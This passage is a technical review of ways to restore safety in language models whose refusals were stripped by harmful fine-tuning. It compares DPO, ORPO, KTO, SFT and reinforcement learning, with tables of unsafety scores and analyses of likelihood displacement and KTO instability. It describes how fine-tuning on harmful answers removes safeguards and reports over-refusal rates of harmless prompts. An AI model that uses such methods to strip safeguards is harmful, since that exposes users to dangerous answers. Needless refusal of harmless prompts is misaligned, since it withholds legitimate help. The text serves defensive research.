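The exception also appeared when Zhang and colleagues repeated the repairs with 500 pairs from another public data set, hh-rlhf. DPO lowered the score by 69 points after AdaLoRA damage but by only five after LoRA damage and two after QLoRA damage. It also did poorly on the version damaged with ORPO, lowering the score by 11 points, while SFT with LoRA lowered it by 27. The paper's text omits this ORPO result when it describes DPO as the best method on this data set except after LoRA and QLoRA damage.

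The exception may matter more to a provider than the average, which counts LoRA and IA3 damage equally. LoRA is one of the most common ways to fine-tune a model, so a provider would see LoRA damage much more often. Zhang and colleagues also damaged Llama with full fine-tuning, which took it to 74%, but they didn't try to repair that version.

### Gemma 2: a partial repair, and repairs that did harm

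Gemma 2 started out much safer, with an unsafety score of 2%, and it was harder to damage.

| Damaged with | Before repair | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| QLoRA | 11 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 7 | 8 | 43 |
| AdaLoRA | 2 | 27 | 21 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 41 |
| IA3 | 2 | 11 | 29 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 42 |
| DPO | 23 | 38 | 42 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 42 |
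| ORPO | 80 | 44 | 49 | 71 | 75 | 41 | 44 |

Only harmful fine-tuning with ORPO damaged Gemma severely, so the last row is the main test of repair on this model. DPO restored the most safety, but it undid only half of the damage, and its lead of three points over ORPO and SFT with LoRA is too small to mean much. After repair with any of the three, the model still gave unsafe answers to more than 40% of the questions, about twenty times its original rate.

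The other rows contain most of the harmful repairs. Of the 36 repairs on Gemma, 22 raised the unsafety score. AdaLoRA and IA3 had left Gemma almost undamaged, with a score of 2%, but repairing it with ORPO raised the score to 41% or 42%. DPO was much safer here. It never raised Gemma's score by more than three points, and slightly lowered it in the four versions damaged with SFT. On Llama, each kind of SFT repair raised the score by five to seven points in the version that DPO had only slightly damaged.

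A deployer who suspects damage should measure it before attempting a repair, because training on a public safety dataset can harm a healthy model.

### Does DPO's objective explain its lead?

DPO restored more safety than ORPO, but ORPO was the most effective method for damaging the four models. Their average unsafety score was 75% after ORPO, compared with 42% after DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in the data. In their damage set, every chosen answer is clearly harmful and every rejected one is a stock refusal. SFT and ORPO both train a model to imitate the chosen answers, which works well when those answers are so uniform. In safe-rlhf, the chosen answers are varied, and each only has to be more benign than the rejected answer in its pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that SFT and ORPO then overfit to the surface wording of the chosen answers, while DPO learns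 the preference for safety that the pairs have in common.

Their direct evidence for this account comes from the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal state at each layer into the words it would produce if processing stopped there. They asked Gemma 2 how best to choke someone. In the original model, words such as "sorry" and "apologize" appeared from layer 27 onwards, and they still appeared after damage with LoRA. After DPO damage, the model produced hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After ORPO damage, words for means of strangling appeared from layer 30.

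This fits the idea that DPO suppresses an answer without teaching a replacement, whereas ORPO does both. But the analysis uses a single prompt, and Zhang and colleagues ran it only on original and damaged models, not on repaired ones, so it can't show why DPO repairs better. To explain that, they cite SafeDPO, a variant of DPO designed for safety training, rather than a test of their own.

The repair scores suggest a different explanation. The training data probably determined the results, because models that started with very different scores ended with similar ones. ORPO's twelve repairs with safe-rlhf started from scores between 2% and 80%, and all ended between 37% and 44%. SFT with LoRA ended between 41% and 46% on all six versions of Llama. If about 40% of the chosen answers in the repair set are unsafe by the judges' standards, a model that imitates them well will end up at about 40%.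 The healthy Gemma would get worse and the damaged Llama would get better, which is what happened.

Preferred answers can be unsafe in this kind of data. SafeDPO adds a safety label to both the preferred and the dispreferred answer in each pair, according to *Suan* (2026), a paper on correcting DPO for safety training. Labeling the preferred answer would be redundant if it were always safe.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' own findings also point towards the data. The repaired models gave unsafe answers in similar categories whichever method had repaired them, and the pattern changed with the data set. And ORPO worked best when they reversed the damage set, so that the chosen answers were explicit refusals. (That set also contained the very questions used to do the damage, which would have made the repair easier.)

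Under both explanations, DPO learns the direction from the worse answer to the better one and can continue past the better one, so mediocre chosen answers don't limit it. The explanations differ on whether cleaner data would help SFT and ORPO. It wouldn't help much if imitation is inherently superficial, but if these methods faithfully copied poor answers, training them on clear refusals might bring them level with DPO. Scoring the 950 chosen answers with the three judges would provide strong evidence about which explanation is right.

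Safety training in Hausa, a West African language, gives some support to the view that DPO and SFT teach different things. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. After DPO, the models still refused every harmful prompt, and they wrongly refused only 11% of harmless ones, an improvement on SFT alone. But the wording of their refusals got worse. After DPO, 94% to 95% of refusals scored low for quality, whereas after SFT alone, 32% or 45% had scored medium or high, depending on the training data. These models had not been harmfully fine-tuned, so the result doesn't show how well either method restores safety, but it suggests that DPO need not cause over-refusal, at least when SFT comes first.

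### How much time and memory did the repairs take?

SFT was generally the fastest, ORPO took slightly longer, and DPO took much longer than either. Zhang and colleagues give the times only in a chart whose scale ends at 3,500 seconds, so even the slowest method took about an hour at most. At this size, DPO's running time is little reason not to try it.

DPO and ORPO used less memory than every kind of SFT except QLoRA. Their objectives can't explain this, because both methods have to process two answers per prompt and DPO also needs a reference model. Zhang and colleagues ran SFT and preference training with different software libraries and kept each library's default settings, so the difference probably comes from a default such as the number of examples processed at once. The memory figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing hardware.

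### Could other settings have changed the ranking?

Default settings may have affected the safety results too. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002 for SFT and 0.00003 for DPO and ORPO, and trained all three for five passes through the data. Because SFT's learning rate was almost seven times as high, comparing it with the preference methods can't separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the learning rate. ORPO did about as well as SFT despite its lower learning rate, and a higher one might have made its results better or worse.

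The comparison between DPO and ORPO is cleaner because both used the same learning rate, though a rate that suits one may not suit the other. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trained DPO and several of its variants for safety at a rate of 0.0000005, one sixtieth of the rate here. LoRA usually needs higher rates than full fine-tuning, which may account for part of that gap. But a rate too high for DPO could also help explain why it overshot to zero and lowered general benchmark scores so much. Zhang and colleagues report neither DPO's β nor ORPO's λ. They also give a single score for each combination, with no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether DPO would succeed and fail on the same versions again.

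The comparison also lacked a control. Some of the recovery might have come from further training of any kind, even without safety data. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) took models that had lost their refusals through direct editing of their weights and trained them on 243,000 ordinary instructions and answers. This alone recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of the refusals in standard chat models. Edited weights may be easier to repair than a model trained on harmful answers, and 243,000 examples is far more than 950. Even so, training a damaged Llama on 950 harmless examples would have shown how much of the repair was due to the safety data.

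The test was also narrow. It covered only two models, both under ten billion parameters, and their results were quite different. It did not include KTO or SimPO, and it left out reinforcement learning because of its cost. None of the DPO runs used the original model as the reference.

### Other comparisons on damaged models

No one seems to have published a replication, or another test of DPO against ORPO on damaged models. *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. It compared SFT on 1,000 safe answers with a new method, which trains the damaged model until its internal representations of harmful requests match those of the original model. The new method needs the original model but no answers, and the study used only 50 harmful requests. It reduced the attack success rate on a harmfully fine-tuned Llama 2 to 0%. SFT also made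 the harmfully fine-tuned models safer, but by less.

Gong and colleagues' tests after benign fine-tuning are more relevant here, because SFT did harm in much the same way as it did on Gemma. Full fine-tuning on 1,000 mathematics problems had raised Llama 2's attack success rate by only eight points, but SFT on safe answers then pushed it to 59 points above the original. In Beaver, another chat model, the rise grew from eight points to 23. SFT did help a Mistral model, cutting the rise from 26 points to 12, compared with 19 for Gong and colleagues' own method. They used different models, data and tests from Zhang and colleagues, so this is good evidence that imitating safe answers can hurt a model that has lost little of its safety. They did not test preference optimization as a repair.

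The other evidence comparing DPO with ORPO comes from ordinary training. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026) compared DPO, ORPO, KTO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, and found that PPO and DPO did best on safety. That agrees with DPO's higher average on damaged models, but it doesn't show whether DPO would keep its lead on a model damaged with LoRA.

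## Is KTO or another objective better than DPO?

No one seems to have tested KTO or SimPO on a deliberately damaged model, so it is unknown whether either would repair one better than DPO. The evidence comes from ordinary safety training, where the starting model refuses only some harmful requests or none. KTO slightly outperformed DPO in the broadest recent comparison but did worse in two others. Differences in settings and labels could explain much of the disagreement.

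### A small lead for KTO in ten languages

Chat models often refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it when asked in a language with little training text, such as Javanese. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, compared ways of closing this gap in four models. They took questions in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali from a public safety set and had GPT-4o write a safe and a harmful answer to each. They trained KTO on the same pairs as the other methods.

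The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on 315 unsafe questions, averaged over ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. R-DPO is DPO with an extra term that discourages needlessly long answers.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 21.7 | 22.0 | 21.2 |
| SFT | 15.6 | 17.1 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| DPO | 14.1 | 19.5 | 18.7 | 8.4 |
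| R-DPO | 14.5 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 9.1 |
| KTO | 12.4 | 18.7 | 17.8 | 7.0 |
| ORPO | 13.1 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 11.1 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 11.1 |

KTO did better than DPO on all four models, and did so again on a second test of 500 questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety comparisons. It also did better than ORPO on every model here except Llama 2. But its lead over DPO was less than one point in four of the eight comparisons. The largest lead was an average of 3.5 points, on Llama 3 in the second test, and about 3.1 of those points came from Swahili, where DPO's rate was 68% and KTO's was 37%. In English, DPO was ahead on both Llama models in that test by two or three answers out of 500. KTO's advantage seems to lie mainly in extending refusals to languages the model handles poorly, which is of little use to someone repairing an English-language assistant.

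Another reason the Qwen averages are hard to interpret is that these models write poor Swahili, and Qin and colleagues count an unintelligible answer as a successful attack. Attack success rates in Swahili stayed above 94% under every method in the table, adding more than nine points to each Qwen average.

The choice of judge also matters. In the second test on Qwen 3, KTO was ahead of DPO (18.0% to 18.9%) when GPT-4o first graded the answers, but DPO was ahead (14.9% to 15.7%) when GPT-5.5 graded the same answers. On Llama 3, KTO stayed ahead under all three judges that Qin and colleagues tried. However, KTO also lowered that model's score on a multilingual test of general knowledge from 48.2 to 33.8, while DPO lowered it only to 41.5, so KTO's lead may simply reflect a larger change to the model.

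### Two comparisons that favour DPO

Doubts about KTO for safety training go back to 2024. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca, an early 7-billion-parameter model, in two stages, usually for helpfulness first and then for safety. When the first stage used DPO, using KTO for the safety stage worked much worse than using DPO again. KTO worked well for the helpfulness stage, so the problem was specific to safety. They guessed that KTO doesn't suit safety training, but left the reason to future work.

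This result is more relevant than its age suggests, because training a model only on safety after it has been trained for something else is close to repairing one after harmful fine-tuning. However, the result is imprecise because the safety test had only 83 prompts.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* tests models more broadly, using prompts from the source of the training data and from two other sources. The starting model was a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA trained to follow instructions but not trained for safety. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that each version answered when it should not have. Responses were sampled with little randomness.

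| Training | Same source as training data | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

The four methods score within six points of each other on familiar prompts, but KTO and ORPO fall far behind on unfamiliar ones. This is a serious weakness for restoring safety, because training data can't include every dangerous question. DPO and PPO refused at most 2.2% of harmless prompts in this setting, so their scores don't come from refusing everything. However, those prompts were ordinary, so the result is weak evidence of how the two methods handle harmless requests that sound dangerous.

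### Why do the comparisons disagree?

KTO may have been at a disadvantage in the second of these studies because of its settings. It had the same learning rate as DPO, although KTO usually needs a higher one, and a β of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for DPO. With a higher β, an example's weight in training falls sooner. Once a refusal has gained 10 nats over KTO's reference point, its weight has fallen from 0.25 to 0.007 if β is 0.5, but only to 0.20 if β is 0.1. The gradient is also multiplied by β, but even so, it is about six times smaller at the higher setting. Qin and colleagues, by contrast, searched over five learning rates for every method, which made their comparison fairer to KTO.

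The labels may explain the 2024 result. DPO requires only a ranking of two answers, whereas KTO requires a label saying whether each answer is good. Wachi and colleagues used pairs of answers ranked by harmlessness, and the higher-ranked answer can still be harmful. If they labelled every higher-ranked answer desirable, KTO would have trained the model to produce some harmful answers. The pairs that GPT-4o wrote for the multilingual study avoid this problem, because one answer is meant to be safe and the other plainly harmful. Poor labels can't explain KTO's weakness on unfamiliar prompts, however, because each training pair in that case also contained one safe and one unsafe answer.

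Wrong labels could also spoil a KTO repair based on the safe-rlhf pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, since some of the chosen answers may be unsafe. Anyone trying KTO on such data should first check each answer's safety separately.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before KTO may also help. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) applied KTO to safety training in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and found that KTO benefited substantially from initial SFT, partly because SFT reduced sudden jumps away from the reference model. In a safety repair, SFT would also give KTO a better reference model, as it would for DPO.

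None of these studies uses a damaged model as the reference. KTO might have an advantage over DPO in that setting because it loses training weight more slowly, but testing this would require an experiment on damaged models.

### Do variants of DPO help?

Researchers have proposed many changes to DPO's loss. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025) tested ten versions on how well they train models to refuse harmful requests involving tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of connecting language models to tools, such as a program that reads and edits files. Halloran wrote requests that misuse these tools but sound friendly, such as asking for a quick look at log files that might contain passwords. The test used 115 of these requests, and a request counted as refused only if the model refused it in all ten attempts.

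On a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, DPO's standard loss did best, at 23.9%, about twice the average of the variants. The variants did not include KTO, ORPO or SimPO, although one, Binary Classifier Optimization, resembles KTO in treating answers as good or bad. All the runs used the same recipe, with a learning rate one sixtieth of the one Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. A variant that takes smaller steps would have learned less under that recipe, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

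Robust DPO (rDPO), one of the losing variants, allows for some labels being wrong. In the multilingual study, it did better than standard DPO on three of the four models in the first test. On Llama 3 it also did better than KTO, with an attack success rate of 6.1%, but the model's general knowledge score dropped from 48.2 to 22.9. R-DPO, another variant, hardly ever improved on standard DPO. There is therefore no good reason to expect a variant to repair a damaged model better than standard DPO.

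Halloran got a larger improvement without changing the loss, by searching the training data for attacks and harmless requests similar to each new request and adding them to the prompt. Adding this to DPO raised the strict refusal rate, averaged over all the models tested, from 6.7% to 24.1%. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those that learned to do this through reinforcement learning gained about half as much from DPO, in relative terms, as the average model. Training one of them for 90 passes through the data instead of 15 did not help much.

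### Do cleaner internal representations make a model safer?

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, examined models' internal activations instead of testing their refusals. They trained three models of three to four billion parameters with PPO, DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), another form of reinforcement learning. Then they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier, to the activations to tell preferred answers from rejected ones.

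KTO made the two kinds of answer easiest to separate, followed by GRPO. PPO and SimPO left the separation about the same. DPO and ORPO made the answers harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, apparently in different ways. After DPO, internal features that the original and trained models shared had rotated, while after ORPO many of them had weakened.

The training data taught general helpfulness, so the probe was separating better answers from worse ones, not safe answers from harmful ones. KTO's better separation therefore doesn't show that it gives a model a firmer grasp of which answers are acceptable. The study didn't measure refusals or attack success. On its one test of behaviour, a set of general conversation tasks scored out of ten, KTO did slightly worse than DPO on Llama (6.31 against 6.45) and Qwen (7.28 against 7.39), and the same on the third model. Better separation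 did not lead to better answers, even on the kind of task the models had been trained for.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't act on, such as the refusal signal that Guo and colleagues detected in a damaged Llama. Sinha and colleagues describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal, because they did not alter the features to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Their results could help researchers decide where to look inside a repaired model, but they are not a reason to choose KTO.

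### Could reinforcement learning repair a damaged model?

DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning methods such as PPO and GRPO, the model writes new answers during training, and high-scoring ones are made more likely. No one seems to have used either to repair a deliberately damaged model.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, PPO reduced the share of DataAdvisor prompts that the model answered harmfully from 91% to 0.4%. PPO used a reward model trained to score helpfulness and safety. Using that reward model only to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model lowered the rate to just 88%, so the improvement came from training the model, not from filtering its output. However, the starting model wrongly answered only 17% of harmful prompts like those used in training, which gave PPO plenty of safe answers to reinforce.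 A badly damaged model would produce far fewer.

This shortage is easiest to see in GRPO, which does without a separate model to estimate how good an answer should be. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them and, in the simplest version, calculates

advantage of an answer = its score − the average score of its group

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in the group is equally harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls this a central limitation of GRPO in safety training and notes that it can happen on difficult harmful prompts.

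How well GRPO works depends heavily on how severe the damage is. Suppose each group has eight answers and the model complies at the same rate on every prompt. If it complies 74% of the time, about 91% of groups will contain at least one refusal. If it complies 98% of the time, as the model damaged by Hu and colleagues did, only 15% will. Real models comply more readily with some prompts than others, so GRPO would probably fix the mild cases and leave the worst ones untouched.

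Two papers suggest ways around this. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) starts the model partway into a harmful answer and increases the penalty with each further harmful token. Two answers that begin badly then get different scores if one stops sooner, and GRPO can learn from the difference. *CHASE* (2026) adds supervised training. In a model with ordinary safety training, GRPO alone raised the refusal rate on adversarially rewritten requests from 0% to 48%. *CHASE* then sampled many answers from that model with a lot of randomness, kept the confirmed refusals, and trained on them together with an equal number of harmless examples. A deployer could try the same with a damaged model, which would make safe answers easier to find.

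Another option is to sample very widely and then use KTO. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts GRPO, which can reinforce only what a model already does fairly consistently, with an earlier KTO experiment that selected the highest- and lowest-scoring of 160 outputs. The concern was that this selection could add a rare harmful strategy to the training data. When repairing a model's safety, it could pick up a rare refusal. The advantage comes from the selection rather than KTO's loss, so DPO could use the selected answers too.

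With distillation, someone who still has the original safe model may not need to search for refusals. A student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each token, which gives it much more information than a single score per answer. Qin and colleagues used each model as its own teacher by giving the teacher copy the English version of a question and asking it to reason in English first. On Llama 3, this reduced the attack success rate to 2.0%, compared with 7.0% for KTO, without changing the general knowledge score. A damaged model can't serve as its own teacher because its English refusals are damaged too. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) therefore uses two teachers to repair a damaged model: the original model for harmful prompts and the fine-tuned model for the customer's task. A provider could use this method, but a deployer would need access to the original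 model.

### When a provider has only single answers

Suppose a provider has 2,000 harmful answers that users reported and 5,000 answers to ordinary requests that users approved. KTO can train on these data directly, but DPO, ORPO and SimPO can't.

DPO needs a preferred response to pair with each rejected one. For plainly dangerous requests, a standard refusal is enough. Halloran paired every attack in the training data with the same refusal message. A provider could pair reported answers with a refusal in minutes and then use DPO, so the lack of pairs alone is a weak reason to choose KTO.

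The data format matters more when a stock refusal would be the wrong reply. A user who asks about the maximum dose of a medicine may deserve a careful answer, which someone has to write. Qin and colleagues put the cost of generating and translating their data with GPT-4o at $650 for safe answers alone and $1,200 for pairs. A provider that already has the reported unsafe answers would pay only for the safe ones, but expert writers would cost more than GPT-4o. KTO lets the provider train on the reported answers without waiting for corrected versions.

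If all the desirable answers belong to ordinary requests, KTO trains the model to avoid certain harmful answers but gives it no examples of what to say instead. The provider would do better to add safe replies to at least some of the reported requests. Those requests would then have both a good and a bad answer, so the provider could also train on them with DPO and compare the results.

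## When does preference training become unstable or make safety worse?

Training a model with DPO solely to refuse dangerous requests can make it refuse fewer of them. The usual cause is likelihood displacement, in which probability shifts from the chosen answers to answers outside the training pairs. With KTO, the model tends to diverge suddenly from the reference model. How much either problem matters depends heavily on the training data.

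### How a refusal can lose probability while the loss falls

DPO rewards a model only for making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever the pair loses must go to other answers. Several groups had already noticed chosen answers losing probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., October 2024) named the effect "likelihood displacement" and showed that the probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

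A hypothetical model can answer a dangerous question in only three ways. The model represents each answer with two numbers, the first for how strongly it refuses and the second for how formal it is. A formal refusal is (1, 1), a casual refusal is (1, 0) and a very formal harmful answer is (−1, 2). The model's internal state is also a pair of numbers, initially (2, 0). An answer's score is the dot product of its pair and the internal state, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

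Suppose the training pair prefers the formal refusal to the casual one. The two refuse equally strongly, so subtracting one from the other leaves only formality, (0, 1). DPO therefore pushes the state towards formality, and the harmful answer is the most formal of the three. Moving the state from (2, 0) to (2, 5) has this effect:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal (chosen) | 49.5% | 26.8% |
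| Casual refusal (rejected) | 49.5% | 0.2% |
| Very formal harmful answer | 0.9% | 73.0% |

The gap between the two refusals has grown from 0 to 5 nats, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, so the training went well by that measure.

Razin and colleagues saw the same displacement in real models, which use thousands of numbers instead of two, when the answers were single words. They asked small models whether they would make a given statement, and trained each model on one prompt to prefer one word over another. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but mostly to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". Displacement is therefore dangerous only if the answers that gain are worse than the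 chosen one. These figures are the largest falls at any point in training, averaged over several runs, so the final values may be less extreme.

### Why training on refusals reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues tried to make two moderately safe chat models safer. They had each model answer about 370 dangerous prompts twice, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to harmful answers, and if both answers were of the same type, they used a general-purpose reward model to pick the better one. After one pass of DPO over these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on prompts outside the training set.

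The models were already fairly safe, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair contains almost no information about whether to refuse. For example, Gemma had twice declined, in nearly the same words, to explain how a terrorist group might infiltrate a government agency. After being trained to prefer one refusal over the other, it answered with a plan.

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one, did not prevent the problem. The chosen answers lost 73 and 66 nats under IPO, compared with 59 and 48 under DPO. A lower learning rate might have done less damage, since Razin and colleagues used the highest rate that still lowered DPO's loss.

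To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity measure from the mathematics of training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

H(w) is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H(l) is the same sum for the rejected answer. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training. On ordinary preference data, groups of pairs with higher scores lost more probability in every model tested, while a count of the differences in wording did not predict the losses.

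Answer length can distort the basic score in safety repair. Inner products between the model's internal states are nearly always positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score, and repair data often pairs a short preferred refusal with a long rejected harmful answer. Razin and colleagues corrected for length in their safety data. The corrected scores were highest for pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers, and lowest for pairs with one of each.

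DPO raised the refusal rate when the filter kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when the filter kept more. If safety labels are available, dropping pairs whose two answers have the same safety label gives much of the benefit without the score.

### Are damaged models less exposed?

A damaged model rarely refuses, so it will seldom produce two refusals to the same prompt, but it will often produce two harmful answers. Training on pairs of harmful answers can also reduce refusals. When Razin and colleagues trained their models only on such pairs, refusals fell as they had with the full data set.

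A deployer who builds preference pairs from the damaged model's own answers would mostly get pairs with two harmful answers. If the model complies with each harmful prompt 74% of the time, 55% of pairs will contain two harmful answers and 38% will contain one harmful answer and one refusal. At 98% compliance, those shares become 96% and 4%. The refusals should therefore come from another source.

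*Safe at the Margins*, the study of safety training in Singlish, suggests that DPO can teach refusal to a model that seldom refuses. Its starting model, SEA-Lion, refused only 9.3% of unsafe prompts. The training pairs favored a refusal written by GPT-4o over SEA-Lion's own answer, and *Safe at the Margins* reports that DPO raised refusals to 92.7%. The trained model also refused 69.4% of harmless prompts, and its DPO data contained no harmless prompts. SEA-Lion had never had harmful fine-tuning, so it may have been easier to train to refuse than a model that had.

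In a badly damaged model, DPO may also suppress the harmful answers in the training pairs while other harmful answers take their place. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) summarizes work by Ren and Sutherland showing that when DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer, that probability tends to move to whichever token was already the most likely. Healthy models largely avoid this risk because, when they face a dangerous question, that token usually begins a refusal, whereas in a badly damaged model it begins a harmful answer.

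Displacement could help explain why DPO failed on the Llama 3.1 model that Zhang and colleagues had damaged with LoRA fine-tuning, but this is a guess because none of these studies measured displacement in a damaged model. Recording the probability of a few harmful answers from outside the training set would test it.

### Remedies that change the loss

The simplest remedy is to add a supervised term to DPO's loss, which penalizes the model when a chosen answer becomes less likely. With this term, Razin and colleagues found that the log-probability of chosen answers rose by 20 nats in Gemma and 29 in Llama, and refusals no longer fell. Filtering the data raised refusals by more. They did not test ORPO or KTO. ORPO already includes a supervised term, which should protect it in the same way unless λ is high. KTO also has some protection, because the loss on an example always rises when its refusal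 becomes less likely.

A model can lose other abilities even when preference training keeps the chosen answers about as probable as before. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks involving financial filings, using DPO with a supervised term and eight random seeds. The probability of the chosen answers barely changed, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected answers came from pushing down the rejected ones. But accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 points, while accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. Yuan did not run a version without the supervised term, so it is unclear whether that term limited the loss or contributed to it.

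*Suan* penalizes movement away from the reference model in either direction, for both the refusal and the harmful answer. If the reference is the damaged model, this penalty would work against the repair, which has to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. But the penalty's pull has an upper limit, and the part of the loss that compares the two answers doesn't use the reference. With a small penalty, the refusal should therefore still become more likely than the harmful answer, which makes the method a promising one to try on damaged models.

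Other recent proposals intervene at different points:

- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the divergence from which DPO's loss derives. Chosen answers still lost probability, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme losses disappeared.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the displacement to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a term that restrains them.
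- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for changes to the model that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of relying on the gap.

All three address ordinary preference training. Yuan also cites a comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants reliably beat the standard version, so a new loss function is less certain to help than better preference pairs.

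Displacement doesn't always reduce safety. *Suan* trained DPO and SafeDPO on models that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, and swaps the two answers when only the chosen one is unsafe. Both methods made the models much safer, even though the chosen answers still lost much of their probability. Most of that probability presumably went to other refusals. Both methods also increased over-refusal and lowered answer quality.

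### Why KTO can lurch

*Safe at the Margins*, published in February 2025, found a different kind of instability in KTO. When KTO started directly from SEA-Lion, its rewards, meaning the changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, oscillated during training. The estimated KL divergence from the reference also jumped suddenly, while rewards on unsafe examples declined. The trained model refused 76.5% of unsafe prompts. Running SFT first prevented the jump, and the model then refused 99.6%, compared with 98.5% after SFT alone.

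KTO alone had a lower rate of toxic answers than SFT followed by KTO (5.5% against 8.7%), but the comparison is unreliable because the toxic answers and refusals after SFT and KTO add up to more than 100%. The classifier must have labelled at least 8% of the answers as toxic even though they were refusals.

A jump in divergence can unbalance KTO because its reference point z₀ is an estimate of that divergence. Suppose β is 0.1, a refusal has gained 20 nats and a harmful answer has lost 20. If z₀ is 0, both have a weight of 0.105. If z₀ jumps to 20, the refusal's weight rises to 0.25 and the harmful answer's falls to 0.018. Training then keeps promoting refusals but almost stops suppressing harmful answers. This fits the hypothesis in *Safe at the Margins* that the jump made the model learn too much from the good examples and too little from the bad ones.

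The modified loss, KTO-S, replaces r − z₀ with

r + S · z₀

where S is 1 if the answer has gained probability and −1 if it has lost some. In the example, the refusal's weight now falls to 0.018 too, so a jump slows training on both answers. The change affects only answers that have gained probability, because for the others the formula is the same as before.

KTO-S made training smoother, with smaller swings in divergence and a faster drop in loss, but hardly changed safety. Models trained with KTO-S refused 75.2% of unsafe prompts without SFT and 99.5% with it, both slightly lower than with standard KTO. After SFT, wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. The evidence therefore supports SFT more strongly than KTO-S as a remedy.

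The diagnosis behind KTO-S is open to doubt because *Safe at the Margins* illustrates the flaw with β = 1, while its experiments used β = 0.1. The example compares two answers that have gained equally, one with a divergence of 5 and the other with a divergence of 10. With β = 1, the second gets 38 times the weight of the first, but with β = 0.1 the weights differ by only 6%. The divergence would have to jump much further to do real harm in the experiments.

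Part of the jump may also come from how KTO estimates z₀. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate, which borrows answers from other prompts, is biased. The Singlish runs used batches of eight, so the estimate would also have been noisy. A borrowed refusal still fits most unsafe prompts, so the estimate could rise sharply just because the model had begun to refuse. After SFT, refusals are already likely under the reference model, which would remove the jump. Measuring the divergence on freshly generated answers would show how much of the jump was real.

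### How much the repair data matter

Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of repair data on Llama 3.1 after harmful fine-tuning, using ORPO for both the damage and the repair. With hh-rlhf, the first repair lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63. In their main experiment, safe-rlhf lowered it to about 0.38 after the same kind of damage. Repair worked best with the damaging data itself, reversed so that the refusals were the chosen answers.

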